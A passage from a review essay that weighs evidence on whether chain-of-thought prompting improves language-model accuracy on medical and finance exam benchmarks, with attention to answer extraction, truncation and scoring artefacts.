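| Meerkat 7B | +4.7 | +0.3 | +3.9 |

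Six of the seven models gained on MedQA, and the average gain was 2.2 points. On the JAMA cases, only GPT-3.5 and Meerkat gained. Most of the losses there were under two points, and a single score has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so they are better described as no benefit than as harm. The Medbullets results are even weaker evidence, because the test has only 308 questions, so one point is about three answers.

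Meerkat and MedAlpaca are both medical models, but only Meerkat gained consistently. Chen and colleagues attribute this to Meerkat's training data, which, unlike MedAlpaca's, included synthetic chains of thought. That is plausible, but the models also differ in size and in many other ways.

### CLEAR: seventeen models, three benchmarks

The broadest comparison so far is *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which tested 15 open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 Chat. The open models answered 1,200 questions from each of MedMCQA, MedQA and the JAMA cases, and the OpenAI models answered 400 from each. Every model answered the same questions under two prompts, one that allowed only a single token and one that asked for step-by-step clinical reasoning first. *CLEAR* also varied the number of wrong options, but the results below are for the usual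 exam format of three wrong options and one right one.

To read such results we need to know how large a difference chance alone could produce. Each question counts as +1 if reasoning corrects the answer, −1 if it spoils it and 0 otherwise. If reasoning changes the outcome on a share $d$ of $n$ questions, the standard error of the accuracy difference is roughly $\sqrt{d/n}$. CLEAR's authors don't publish $d$, but the study of Google's MedGemma discussed below found about 0.30 on MedMCQA. With that value,

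$$\sqrt{0.30/1200} \approx 1.6 \text{ points}, \qquad \sqrt{0.30/400} \approx 2.7 \text{ points}.$$

For an open model, a four-point change is about two and a half standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The last two rows of the table show how many changes were at least that large.

| | MedMCQA | MedQA | JAMA cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models that gained, of 17 | 10 | 12 | 7 |
| Mean accuracy difference | +0.6 | +0.7 | −2.0 |
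| Mean without Qwen 3 8B | +0.9 | +2.6 | −0.9 |
| Models gaining 4 points or more | 3 | 7 | 1 |
| Models losing 4 points or more | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B distorts the averages because it lost 29.8 points on MedQA and 19.1 on the JAMA cases. Excluding this model, the mean gain on MedQA is 2.6 points, close to the 2.2 calculated from Chen and colleagues' figures for an older set of models.

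Qwen 3 8B's MedQA score fell from 63.6% to about 34%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, while the other three Qwen 3 models gained between 2.8 and 9.3 points. Medical reasoning seems unlikely to hurt one model so much while helping both smaller and larger ones, so the cause was probably a fault in how that model ran or in how the program read its answers. Qwen 3 models also have a thinking mode, and Guo and colleagues don't mention in their methods section whether they switched it off.

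GPT-5.2 Chat is the more important exception, since it was the strongest model in the study. When it answered directly, it scored 84.0% on MedMCQA, 92.2% on MedQA and 78.5% on the JAMA cases. With reasoning, its scores fell by 10.0, 11.5 and 13.2 points. Drops that large are very unlikely to be due to chance, even on 400 questions.

The cause may still lie in the test rather than in the model's medical reasoning. GPT-5.2 Chat's MedQA score with reasoning works out to about 81%, slightly below the 82.6% that the 2023 version of GPT-4 reached with reasoning in Chen and colleagues' comparison. It would be surprising if step-by-step reasoning made a much newer model worse at licensing questions than GPT-4. Guo and colleagues report that fewer than 0.001% of responses were unreadable to their program, but that figure covers only responses in which the program found no answer. A program can also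 pick the wrong letter from a long discussion of four options. Until someone checks whether this happened, the GPT-5.2 result is a warning about one model under one pair of prompts.

Guo and colleagues suggest that models overthink MedMCQA questions that need only a remembered fact, and that the JAMA cases differ too much from the text the models learned from. Neither idea explains GPT-5.2 Chat's loss on MedQA, where most models gained. The first also rests on a misstatement, because they write that reasoning harmed most models on MedMCQA, but in their results 10 of the 17 improved, three of them by less than a point. The results support the smaller claim that reasoning makes little difference on MedMCQA for most models.

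GPT-4o gained on neither MedMCQA nor MedQA; only open models did. Hoshino and colleagues did find that reasoning raised GPT-4o's accuracy on MedMCQA, from 75.07% to 76.76%, but they used all 4,183 validation questions, and a sample of 400 is too small to detect a gain of 1.7 points. Their test is also a good one for recall, because few of the questions appear to involve calculation (only 16 contain an equals sign). Voting over five chains of thought raised accuracy to 77.67%, and voting over twenty gave no further gain (77.41%).

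The evidence is mixed on whether reasoning helps more when there are more wrong options to eliminate. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the average gain from reasoning on MedQA rose from 2.2 points with four options to 3.1 with five. In Guo and colleagues' tests of 15 open models, it barely changed, from 1.5 points to 1.7.

Guo and colleagues also cite Jeon and Kim's 2025 comparison of chain-of-thought techniques on medical questions, which they say found no consistent improvement. Sadanandan and Behzadan, who ran the MedGemma study, say the same paper shows that gains depend on the technique and the dataset.

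### Recognising that no option is right

Unlike someone taking a multiple-choice exam, a doctor weighing four diagnoses can't assume that one of them is correct. In a second experiment, Guo and colleagues replaced the right answer to each question with "None of the Above" and told the models to choose it if they could rule out every other option.

Models did badly at this, and reasoning helped them more than it had helped their ordinary accuracy.

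| | MedMCQA | MedQA | JAMA cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose "None of the Above", direct answering | 32.1% | 38.4% | 26.0% |
| Change with reasoning | +8.5 | +4.0 | +2.4 |
| Change in ordinary accuracy with reasoning | +0.6 | +0.7 | −2.0 |

Reasoning through the options one by one may make it easier to notice that none of them fits. Even so, average accuracy with reasoning is only about 41%, 42% and, on the JAMA cases, 28%, compared with 25% for guessing among four options.

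The gain is hard to interpret because Guo and colleagues never offered "None of the Above" alongside the right answer, so a model that always chose it would get a perfect score. Part of what they measured may therefore be how readily a model picks that option. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, for example, chose it on 78.2% of the altered MedQA questions when answering directly and on 53.0% after reasoning, although reasoning raised its accuracy on the ordinary questions by 8.3 points. Its high direct score probably reflects a bias toward that option more than careful elimination of the others.

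The wording of the last option also matters. GPT-5.2 Chat rejected the options on about half of the altered JAMA cases when the last option read "None of the Above", but on only a quarter when it read "I don't know". Reasoning raised both rates but did not close the gap.

### A medical model that loses accuracy

Sadanandan and Behzadan tested the 4-billion-parameter version of MedGemma, which Google trained on medical text, on 4,183 MedMCQA questions without worked examples. Accuracy fell from 47.6% when the model answered directly to 41.9% when it reasoned first. Reasoning corrected 512 answers but changed 750 from right to wrong, and chance would rarely produce a gap this large. Some of the new errors would be dangerous in practice. On a question about which drug treats acute gout, the model correctly chose colchicine when answering directly. Its chain of thought included the facts that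 allopurinol is for long-term prevention and colchicine works for sudden attacks. But it then covered colchicine's side effects, which weren't part of the question, and ended with allopurinol, a drug that doctors don't start during an attack.

Another question concerned organophosphate poisoning, which certain pesticides cause by blocking the enzyme that clears a signalling chemical from the nerves. In its chain of thought, the model identified the poisoning and named atropine, the correct antidote. It then reasoned further and chose neostigmine, which blocks the same enzyme and would make the patient worse.

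In both cases, the model stated the fact that settles the question before giving the wrong answer. Sadanandan and Behzadan conclude that the model reasons itself out of correct answers. They also point to the length of the reasoning, since 90.7% of the failed responses they examined were longer than 500 characters. But most chains of thought are that long, so this is weak evidence without the same figure for successful responses.

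A simpler explanation for some of the failures may be MedGemma's bias toward option A. A was the right answer to 32.2% of the questions, but the model chose it 45.9% of the time when answering directly and 52.3% of the time after reasoning. Sadanandan and Behzadan print the options for three of the failures, including the gout question, and in all three the model wrongly chose A. Perhaps it falls back on the first option when its reasoning ends without a clear conclusion. The researchers also cut responses off at 256 tokens, which would leave some chains of thought without any conclusion.

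The size of the loss from reasoning depends on the prompt used for comparison. A bare prompt containing only the question and its options, with no instruction to reason or to answer with a letter, scored 43.0%. That is 4.6 points lower than with a line or two of instructions, a drop nearly as large as the one from adding reasoning. Including three worked examples in the prompt reversed the effect of reasoning. Direct answering fell to 35.7%, while reasoning scored 40.8%, a gain of 5.1 points with the same model and questions. The most accurate method, at 51.8%, was to take whichever of the four letters the model rated most probable, without having it write anything.

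CLEAR includes the general-purpose Gemma 3 models on which Google based MedGemma. Chain-of-thought prompting raised the accuracy of all four on MedMCQA, by 0.8 to 4.2 points. The 4-billion-parameter version rose from 45.6% to 49.8%, while MedGemma of the same size fell. Medical training may have made the model worse at explicit reasoning, as Sadanandan and Behzadan suggest, but the two studies also used different prompts and samples of questions. Running both models under the same conditions would test this directly.

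### Do patient cases gain more than recall questions?

There is good reason to expect chain-of-thought prompting to help on medical exam questions. Many MedQA questions, like the one about inherited ALS, require a step beyond the diagnosis, and a chain of thought lets the model write down the disease first. A question about a single fact has no such intermediate step.

Some evidence suggests that reasoning works better on MedQA than on MedMCQA. It lowered InstructGPT's accuracy by 3.6 points on MedMCQA but did not lower it on MedQA. In CLEAR, accuracy changed more favorably with reasoning on MedQA than on MedMCQA for 11 of the 15 open models. Seven of the 17 models gained at least four points on MedQA, and three models gained that much on MedMCQA.

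The JAMA cases gained least from chain-of-thought prompting, even though they have the longest and most detailed patient descriptions, averaging 371 tokens with the question and options, against 137 for MedQA. For 12 of the 15 open models in CLEAR, chain-of-thought compared less favorably with direct answering on the JAMA cases than on MedQA. Chen and colleagues conclude that such cases are intrinsically harder for models to reason about.

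Another possible reason is that the models didn't see the images. JAMA's cases often come with a photograph or scan, which Chen and colleagues left out because they were testing models on text. Guo and colleagues did the same. Eye and skin diseases make up a large part of the collection, and for these the image may show the finding that decides the answer. If so, the model has to reason from incomplete evidence, and more reasoning can lead it to choose confidently among options that the text alone doesn't distinguish.

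Pal and Sankarasubbu (2024), in *Gemini Goes to Med School*, provide evidence against the whole distinction. They tested Google's Gemini Pro on MedQA, MedMCQA and the medical subjects of MMLU, once with five solved examples and no reasoning, and once with chain-of-thought prompting and a vote over several samples.

| Test | Five examples | Reasoning and vote | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 59.0% | 66.7% | +7.7 |
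| MMLU professional medicine | 76.6% | 83.3% | +6.7 |
| MedMCQA | 54.8% | 62.2% | +7.4 |
| MMLU anatomy | 69.4% | 76.9% | +7.5 |
| MMLU medical genetics | 77.8% | 80.8% | +3.0 |
| MMLU clinical knowledge | 78.0% | 77.7% | −0.3 |
| PubMedQA | 69.8% | 69.8% | 0.0 |

MedQA and professional medicine consist largely of patient cases, while MedMCQA and anatomy are mostly recall. All four gained about seven points. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of reasoning from that of voting. The two MMLU subjects, professional medicine and anatomy, are also small, and the 7.5-point gain in anatomy is only about ten questions. But MedMCQA is large and its gain is nearly the same as MedQA's, so if patient cases benefited more than recall questions, the difference should have been visible.

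GPT-5.2 Chat also does not fit the expected pattern, since it lost slightly more on MedQA than on MedMCQA. Qwen 2.5 72B, the largest open model in CLEAR, does not fit it either. It lost 6.5 points on MedQA and gained 2.2 on MedMCQA.

These comparisons are all between benchmarks, which differ in country, length, difficulty and style as well as in how much they test recall. A fairer test would compare the two prompts on different types of question within a single benchmark. Chen and colleagues split MedQA into questions for Step 1 of the licensing exam, which rely mainly on textbook knowledge, and questions for the more clinical Steps 2 and 3. However, they published the split only for direct answering, where six of the seven models scored about equally well on both parts. Running both prompts on the quarter of MedMCQA questions that are labelled by type would show whether the small average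 gain on that benchmark comes from a minority of questions that need several steps, as it does on MMLU.

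## Does it help on finance exams and financial question answering?

In the main finance studies, chain-of-thought prompting changed average accuracy by between −1 and +8 percentage points. Results for single models vary much more, from a gain of 25 points to a loss of 11, and one 2026 competition entry lost 70 points on a set of 43 Greek questions. Some of this spread arises because finance exams mix recall with arithmetic, and much of the rest comes from prompts and grading. The evidence that reasoning helps with calculation is fairly good, but there is very little evidence on finance questions that require only recall.

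### Three kinds of finance question

Conceptual questions ask what a rule, theory or instrument is. A sample question from the CFA Institute, which runs the CFA exams, asks for the most likely assumption of technical analysis, the practice of predicting prices from past price patterns. The correct answer is that market trends reflect irrational human behaviour. Answering this mainly requires recall, so written steps should add little.

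Calculation questions supply the inputs and require a formula. Suppose a bond pays 5 at the end of each of the next three years, plus 100 at the end of the third, and investors require a return of 6% a year. Its price is

$$\frac{5}{1.06} + \frac{5}{1.06^2} + \frac{105}{1.06^3} \approx 4.72 + 4.45 + 88.16 = 97.33.$$

A model that answers directly has to reach 97.33 without writing down any of the three terms, so these questions should gain most.

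FinQA contains questions about companies' financial reports. For example, if a company's revenue rose from $480 million one year to $516 million the next, it grew by (516 − 480)/480 = 7.5%. The arithmetic is easy, but the two figures may sit among dozens of others in the report. Written steps should help here too, because the model can note which figures it has picked before it calculates, but the answer will still be wrong if those figures come from the wrong row.

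CFA exams mix questions that need a calculation with questions that don't, and estimates of the proportions differ. Callanan, Mbakwe and colleagues (2023), in *Can GPT models be Financial Analysts?*, found that 42.4% of the Level I questions in their mock exams needed a calculation, ranging from 0.7% in Ethics to 70.5% in Quantitative Methods. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Financial Reasoning*, used a GPT model to classify the questions in a later set of mock exams and got 18% for Level I.

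### ChatGPT and GPT-4 on Levels I and II

Callanan and colleagues tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on five Level I and two Level II mock exams. The direct prompt asked for the correct letter. The chain-of-thought prompt also told the model to reason step by step and show its calculations.

| Model and exam | Direct answering | Chain of thought | Accuracy difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Level I | 58.8% | 58.0% | −0.8 |
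| ChatGPT, Level II | 46.6% | 47.2% | +0.6 |
| GPT-4, Level I | 73.2% | 74.0% | +0.8 |
| GPT-4, Level II | 57.4% | 61.4% | +4.0 |

The only sizeable gain was GPT-4's four points on Level II. This took it past 60%, which Callanan and colleagues estimate is roughly the pass mark (the CFA Institute doesn't publish the actual one). Two Level II exams normally contain 176 questions, so four points is about seven answers, and the gain could be luck, though Callanan and colleagues think it is real. Level II case descriptions make the prompt about ten times longer, and written steps may help a model pick out the relevant facts. But ChatGPT had the same cases and gained almost nothing.

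Both models did worse on Quantitative Methods with reasoning, ChatGPT by 3.9 points and GPT-4 by 2.0, even though it was the Level I topic with the most calculation. This is harder to reconcile with the large gains on mathematics in MMLU. To find out why reasoning helped so little, Callanan and colleagues read every Level I answer that was right without reasoning and wrong with it. The percentages they report are consistent with 58 such answers for ChatGPT and 28 for GPT-4. If the five exams had the usual 180 questions each, reasoning corrected about 51 wrong answers for ChatGPT and 35 for GPT-4.

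About half of the spoiled answers contained a knowledge error, such as a misunderstood concept or a wrong formula. Calculation errors made up 17% for ChatGPT and 29% for GPT-4. In 19% of ChatGPT's spoiled answers and 11% of GPT-4's, the reasoning was entirely correct but the model chose the wrong letter. Callanan and colleagues suspect that in some of these cases the model produced the letter before the reasoning, because they used a software interface that returns answers in a fixed structure. If so, they counted some direct answers as chains of thought.

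In their topic scores, GPT-4 also does worse with reasoning at Level I, by 14.7 points on Fixed Income and 9.8 on Equity Investments, but these losses probably aren't real. They look like the result of a copying mistake, because GPT-4's Fixed Income score with reasoning is identical to ChatGPT's, and its direct score on Equity Investments is identical to its direct score on Ethics, including the margins of error.

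### Small models and models trained for finance

*FinCoT* (Nitarach, Sirichotedumrong and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 1,032 CFA-style questions. The questions cover Levels I and II but average only about 70 tokens, including the instructions, so few can include a long case. The table compares a plain prompt, which doesn't ask for reasoning, with a generic instruction to reason step by step. The last three models had extra training on finance.

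| Model | Plain prompt | Step by step | Difference | Tokens written under plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B (base) | 54.1% | 67.8% | +13.8 | 450 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 69.7% | 75.7% | +6.0 | 50 |
| Qwen3 8B (base) | 63.2% | 72.6% | +9.4 | 890 |
| Qwen3 8B | 74.4% | 82.4% | +7.9 | 320 |
| Qwen3 8B, thinking mode | 88.2% | 89.1% | +0.9 | 1,520 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 52.8% | 77.8% | +25.0 | 270 |
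| Fin-R1 7B | 65.7% | 75.2% | +9.5 | 880 |
| DianJin-R1 7B | 78.4% | 67.7% | −10.7 | 2,180 |
| Fin-o1 8B | 79.7% | 79.4% | −0.3 | 460 |

The average gain is 6.8 points, but the plain prompt rarely produced a direct answer. Only Qwen2.5 7B Instruct wrote as little as 50 tokens, so its 6.0-point gain is the table's clearest comparison of chain-of-thought with direct answering. The other models wrote hundreds or thousands of tokens, though some of that text may have come after the answer, too late to affect it. The technical report *THaLLE* (2024), which used the same questions and the same plain prompt, describes Llama 3 8B choosing a letter first and justifying it afterwards.

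Gemma's 25-point gain is probably inflated. *THaLLE* reports that the older and smaller Gemma 7B scored 60.3% on these questions with the plain prompt, while *FinCoT* reports 52.8% for Gemma 3 12B. Similarly, Llama 3 8B scored 63.9% in *THaLLE*, but the later Llama 3.1 8B scored 46.3% in *FinCoT*. The *THaLLE* grading program accepted either the letter or the text of the chosen option. A stricter program would miss some correct answers under a loose prompt, so a prompt that asks for orderly steps might seem to improve the model's financial reasoning. Without Gemma, the average gain falls to 4.6 points.

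The instruction to reason helped one finance model, hurt another and made no difference to the third. DianJin-R1 lost the most accuracy, but it wrote about 2,200 tokens under either prompt, so its loss doesn't show how reasoning compares with not reasoning. Nitarach and colleagues suggest that outside instructions conflict with the routines such models learned in training. Response length may also have lowered accuracy in some tests. When they added a worked procedure for economics questions to the prompt, DianJin-R1's responses averaged 12,650 tokens, so many probably reached the 16,384-token limit, and its accuracy fell to 55.5%.

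*FinCoT* proposes a method of the same name, which adds flowcharts of how an expert would tackle each kind of problem. The flowchart for derivatives, for example, goes from identifying the contract to gathering market data to choosing a valuation model. Average accuracy across the nine models was 76.4% with the generic instruction, 76.8% with marked sections for thinking and answering, and 77.0% with the flowcharts. The expert content therefore added almost nothing to accuracy, although it made some responses much shorter. *FinCoT* also lists scores under topic names such as "Derivatives". Each score comes from using that topic's flowchart for all the questions, so the scores can't be used to tell which topics gain from reasoning.

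### Level III: cases and essays

*Advanced Financial Reasoning at Scale* (Shetty, Upadhayaya and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 models on 60 multiple-choice questions and 43 essay questions from mock Level III exams. Its chain-of-thought method always used self-consistency, with three or five samples per question. It also tested Self-Discover, which prompts the model to choose reasoning methods, adapt them to the problem and apply them in one response.

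| Prompt | Multiple choice | Cost of the multiple-choice test | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 61.8% | $0.26 | 57.4 |
| Self-Discover | 68.6% | $0.69 | 46.3 |
| Chain of thought, 3 samples | 69.1% | $1.70 | 60.4 |
| Chain of thought, 5 samples | 69.6% | $2.84 | 61.0 |

The 7.8-point gain on multiple choice combines the effects of reasoning and voting, since the study has no result for a single chain of thought. Most of the gain probably comes from reasoning, because Self-Discover gained 6.8 points without a vote, and going from three samples to five added only half a point.

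The top-scoring model also differed from the average. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 76.7% with the direct prompt and 75.0% with three chains of thought, a difference of one question. It is a reasoning model, so it reasons under either prompt.

The gain on essays was smaller, at 3.7 points, plausibly because a direct essay already contains some reasoning. The grading behind this gain was also weak. With chain-of-thought prompting, each model rated its own three or five essays and submitted its favourite, which GPT-4.1 then graded. Shetty and colleagues also hired a certified expert, who gave 5.6 points more than GPT-4.1 on average. The expert graded only the essays from the three-sample method, so it is unknown whether a human grader would have found the 3.7-point gain. One finance-trained model, Palmyra-Fin, scored higher without the chain-of-thought instruction, with 58.4 for its direct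 essays and 50.3 with three samples.

### Conceptual and calculation errors in older and newer models

Yao and colleagues used 1,560 multiple-choice questions from official mock exams at all three levels, with 1,186 labelled conceptual and 374 labelled calculation. Their set-up comes close to a comparison of two prompts, though they didn't run one. The required response format put the letter before a short explanation, so GPT-4o answered more or less directly. OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini are reasoning models, so they reasoned before answering.

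| Model | Conceptual | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 44.7% |
| o3-mini | 81.3% | 88.5% |
| o1 | 90.6% | 92.5% |

GPT-4o got fewer than half of the calculations right, and they account for 46% of its errors. For o1 and o3-mini, calculations account for only 20% and 16% of the errors. The comparison with o3-mini is the most useful because it is a small model that probably doesn't know more finance than GPT-4o. o3-mini got 185 more questions right than GPT-4o, and 164 of those were calculations. Calculations therefore account for 89% of the improvement but make up only 24% of the questions. Similarly, most of the gain on MMLU came from symbolic subjects. However, the models were also trained differently, so reasoning may not explain all of the improvement.

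Yao and colleagues also read the errors that remained after they gave the models relevant passages from the CFA curriculum. In 111 of its 428 wrong answers, GPT-4o gave a correct explanation but chose the wrong letter. The two reasoning models made this mistake three times each. A model that has to choose a letter before it works out the answer will sometimes reach the right answer after it has already chosen a wrong letter. If GPT-4o had reasoned first and got all 111 right, its accuracy would have risen by 7 points. That is an upper limit, because a longer chain would have made some of its other answers wrong.

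### Questions that only test knowledge

The Ethics part of Callanan and colleagues' exams is the closest to a purely conceptual test run both with and without chain-of-thought prompting. At Level I, ChatGPT scored 59.2% either way, and GPT-4 fell from 80.3% to 78.9% with chain-of-thought. At Level II, ChatGPT rose from 31.3% to 37.5% and GPT-4 from 43.8% to 56.3%. The four Level II scores are all consistent with a set of 16 questions. If so, ChatGPT gained only one correct answer and GPT-4 only two. Level II Ethics questions also come with a long case, so they test applying a rule as well as remembering it.

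Reasoning models had mixed results on Ethics. In Yao and colleagues' tests at Levels II and III, o1 answered 85 of 102 questions correctly and o3-mini answered 61, compared with 72 for GPT-4o. Giving the models passages from the curriculum helped more consistently, raising accuracy on conceptual questions by 2 to 3 points for all three.

*CFinBench* (2024), a benchmark of Chinese finance questions, compares answer-only and chain-of-thought prompts on multiple-choice questions, using GPT-4 and two open models. It concludes that chain-of-thought prompting doesn't necessarily improve results, and cites the same finding on two other Chinese benchmarks, FinEval and C-Eval.

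This evidence is thin, and none of these studies separates conceptual finance questions from calculation questions and then runs both prompts on each group. The small amount of data is consistent with the near-zero average gain on the recall subjects of MMLU, but also with a gain or loss of several points. Running GPT-4o again on Yao and colleagues' labelled questions, with the explanation before the answer, would be enough to settle this.

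### A loss of 70 points

The largest losses come from a July 2026 entry to FinMMEval, a competition on financial exam questions in several languages. In *Language-Routed RAG and Direct Option Scoring for Multilingual Financial QA*, Ayela and Sahni (2026) compared chain-of-thought prompting, using a vote over five samples, with two direct methods. Both direct methods show the model five similar solved questions before the new one. In one, the model writes the answer letter, and in the other, the program picks the letter with the highest answer-token probability.

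| Questions | Letter probability | Written letter | Chain of thought, 5 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greek (43) | 90.7% | 90.7% | 20.9% |
| English (35) | 80.0% | 71.4% | 45.7% |
| Arabic (175) | 61.7% | 69.7% | 62.0% |
| Chinese (8,869) | 62.4% | 62.2% | 66.3% |

The English questions are a finance-related part of MMLU. The loss is 34.3 points (12 answers) on those and 69.8 points (30 answers) on the Greek questions. Even on such small sets, these gaps are too large to be due to chance. However, on the Chinese set, the only large one, chain-of-thought prompting was about four points ahead when Ayela and Sahni stopped the run at 5,580 questions.

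In English, reading the answer from the model's probabilities scored 8.6 points higher than having it write a letter. That difference explains a little of the loss and leaves 25.7 points unexplained. In Greek, the two direct methods tied, so the choice between them explains none of the loss.

The solved examples may matter more. The Greek task is to sort financial texts into six categories, and the system drew its examples from 171 labelled texts in the same dataset. Five similar texts with their labels may almost reveal the category, so direct answering could do well by copying the pattern. In the prompt that Ayela and Sahni print for direct scoring, the examples show only letters, which would give little guidance to a model that has to write out its reasoning.

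Answer format most likely caused the rest. A score of 20.9% is about what guessing among six categories would produce, and a model that can classify 91% of the texts correctly is unlikely to lose that ability by discussing them. Ayela and Sahni say that in Greek the model wrote narrative instead of choosing a category. For English, they blame inconsistent response formats across the five samples. Either problem could leave the program with no usable letter, but they don't report how many chains of thought it failed to read.

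In their own system, leaving the thinking mode of Qwen3 14B switched on lowered the probability method's score on the Arabic questions from 71.7% to near chance. The drop came from a format problem, not from the model getting worse at finance. The next token was now the start of the model's reasoning, so the program was reading the letter probabilities in the wrong place.

Kurtulush's MMLU tests also make a true loss of 34 points hard to believe. The English result comes from Qwen2.5 14B, and the 7B and 32B versions gained 4.6 and 2.4 points on those tests. The FinMMEval losses are poor evidence that reasoning makes a model worse at finance, though they are good evidence that a system can fail badly if someone adds reasoning without checking how it reads the answers.

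### Reports, tables and programs

For questions over company reports, researchers have mostly moved on from whether a model should write steps to what kind of steps it should write. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, had models write a short program instead of doing the arithmetic in prose. For the revenue question above, the program would be:

```
old = 480
new = 516
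answer = (new - old) / old
```

An interpreter then runs the program and returns 0.075. The model still has to find the two figures and choose the formula, but it can no longer get the division wrong.

Chen and colleagues tested having models write programs to solve five sets of mathematics problems and three sets of financial questions, mainly with OpenAI's Codex. This beat chain-of-thought prompting by about 12% on average. That average combines finance and mathematics, and Codex was much worse at arithmetic than current models.

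FinQA suits this approach because each question comes with a small program, such as "subtract 480 from 516, then divide by 480". *A Robustly Optimized Long Text to Math Models for Numerical Reasoning* (2022) describes two ways to score an answer, by whether the program is right and by whether the final number is right. The second is more lenient because a wrong program can produce the right number by luck.

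Recent comparisons with direct answering are scarce. *Program of Thoughts for Financial Reasoning* (2025) includes direct answering and chain-of-thought prompting as baselines on FinQA, but takes both sets of scores from Chen and colleagues' work with older GPT and Codex models. *FinanceMath* (2023) compares chain-of-thought prompts with program-writing prompts. *XFinBench* (2025) uses step-by-step prompts for true-or-false statements, multiple choice and calculation, and adds a program prompt for calculation only. The assumption behind these benchmarks seems to be that a model should write something before it gives a number, which is reasonable given how poorly GPT-4o did on calculations when it had to answer first. But this leaves no good recent estimate of the gain from chain-of-thought prompting on FinQA or on similar sets such as TAT-QA, which also combines text with tables.

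Writing a program can only fix arithmetic errors, and newer models make few of those. In Yao and colleagues' error analysis, a wrong calculation with the right formula accounted for 51 of GPT-4o's 428 errors, 7 of o3-mini's 225 and 5 of o1's 112. Missing or mistaken knowledge was far more common, and a program can't correct a wrong formula. Program-writing prompts therefore probably help less on exam questions today than they did in 2022. This may not hold for long reports with large, awkward figures.

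### The latest exam scores

Reasoning models now do very well on CFA exams. In *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams*, Patel, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested such models on 980 mock questions, and most of them passed all three levels. GPT-5 scored 94.3% on Level II, compared with 57.4% for GPT-4 with direct answering in 2023. Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 97.6%, apparently on Level I, although the abstract lists it as Level II. It scored 92.0% on the Level III essay questions.

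*FinExam-10K* (Lin, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is the newest and largest test, and it is harder. It contains 10,198 questions from all three CFA levels and both parts of the Financial Risk Manager exam. The best of 17 models scored 85.29%. Missing information may explain some of the errors, because only 7,625 of the questions include everything needed to answer them. All 17 models got 47 of those complete questions wrong.

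## Why do studies of the same question disagree?

Most reported differences between chain-of-thought prompting and direct answering on knowledge questions are under six points. Ordinary choices about how to run a test can move a score by that much, and they often affect one prompt more than the other. For example, a length limit can cut off a chain of thought but not a one-letter answer. Chance alone can add several points when a test has only a few hundred questions.

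### Responses that are cut off or misread

Sadanandan and Behzadan found that reasoning lowered MedGemma's accuracy on MedMCQA by 5.7 points, but they limited every response to 256 tokens, or roughly 1,000 characters of English. Over 90% of the harmful chains they examined were longer than 500 characters, so the limit may have cut many of them off before they reached a conclusion.

One of the paper's printed examples suggests that the 256-token limit on responses affected the results. A six-month-old has a thick white patch inside the cheek that leaves a red mark when rubbed, and the right answer is (D), candidiasis, a yeast infection. MedGemma chose D when answering directly. Under the chain-of-thought prompt, it first described option A, tuberculosis, as rare in children, then option B as less common in infants. The response reached the limit there, and the program recorded A.

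The program took the first valid letter it found, so it could return A for any unfinished response that discussed the options in order. Sadanandan and Behzadan argue that answer extraction can't explain the loss, because the program failed to read only 2.1% of the chains of thought and 1.4% of the direct answers. But those percentages don't include responses misread as A. The program recorded about 268 more A answers from MedGemma with reasoning than without it, and the net loss was 238. Misreading could account for much of the loss, though only rereading the responses would show whether it does.

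*Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (Jo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applied five answer-extraction rules to MMLU responses from five reasoning models, and the models' ranking changed with the rule. One strict rule put Qwen3 8B ahead of both larger Qwen3 models. The researchers then gave each model its own reasoning back, followed by "Answer:", and took the most probable option. This raised accuracy by 1.2 to 5.0 points over the best rule for each model, and the largest Qwen3 model came first. An extraction error of five points would be as large as the whole gain from chain-of-thought prompting on MMLU. Even with a limit of 4,096 tokens, 2.8% to 6.8% of responses were unfinished, mainly because the model had begun to repeat itself.

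A lenient scoring rule can instead make scores too high. Bayram (2026), in *Turkish MMLU Pro*, scored direct answers from 22 models to 100 Turkish exam questions with two programs. The lenient program gave scores 2 to 13 points higher, partly because it could replace a wrong letter with a similar option that happened to be right. The standard MMLU-Pro program, as *ABCD* (2026) describes it, falls back on a stray capital letter from A to J, which in a chain of thought could be the pronoun "I".

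Unreadable answers can also make the gain from reasoning look smaller. In tests by Sprague and colleagues on MMLU-Pro without worked examples, Llama 3.1 8B scored 38.0% answering directly and 44.8% with reasoning, but their program could not read 1.0% of the direct answers and 13.1% of the chains. If the program counted these as wrong, and they would have been right as often as the readable ones, the scores would be 38.4% and 51.6%, a gain of 13 points instead of 7. The true gain is probably in between, since a model is more likely to run out of space before answering a hard question.

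### Reading the option probabilities

Cloze scoring, the method Hendrycks and colleagues used for MMLU, takes the model's most probable option letter as its answer, which avoids extracting an answer from written text. On MedMCQA, it gave 51.8% accuracy for the 4-billion-parameter MedGemma, 4.2 points higher than with its best prompt, and 64.5% for the 27-billion-parameter MedGemma. Sadanandan and Behzadan conclude that the written answers understate the models' knowledge.

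This makes their prompted scores poor measures of knowledge, but it doesn't settle whether reasoning hurts. Cloze scoring is itself a form of direct answering, so reasoning appears to lower MedGemma's score by about 10 points, from 51.8% to 41.9%. Testing the reasoning on equal terms would require measuring the option probabilities after the chain of thought, as Jo and colleagues did, but Sadanandan and Behzadan didn't do this.

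The 4.2-point advantage is also hard to explain. In these tests the model always wrote its most probable token, so a direct answer that starts with a letter should start with the letter that cloze scoring picks. The two methods can disagree only if the response started with other text or if the prompts differed. The figure for the larger model is weaker still, because it is based on 1,000 questions and the study gives no prompted score for that model on MedMCQA. The 26-point advantage that Sadanandan and Behzadan report is the difference between this figure and the model's score on PubMedQA, a different test.

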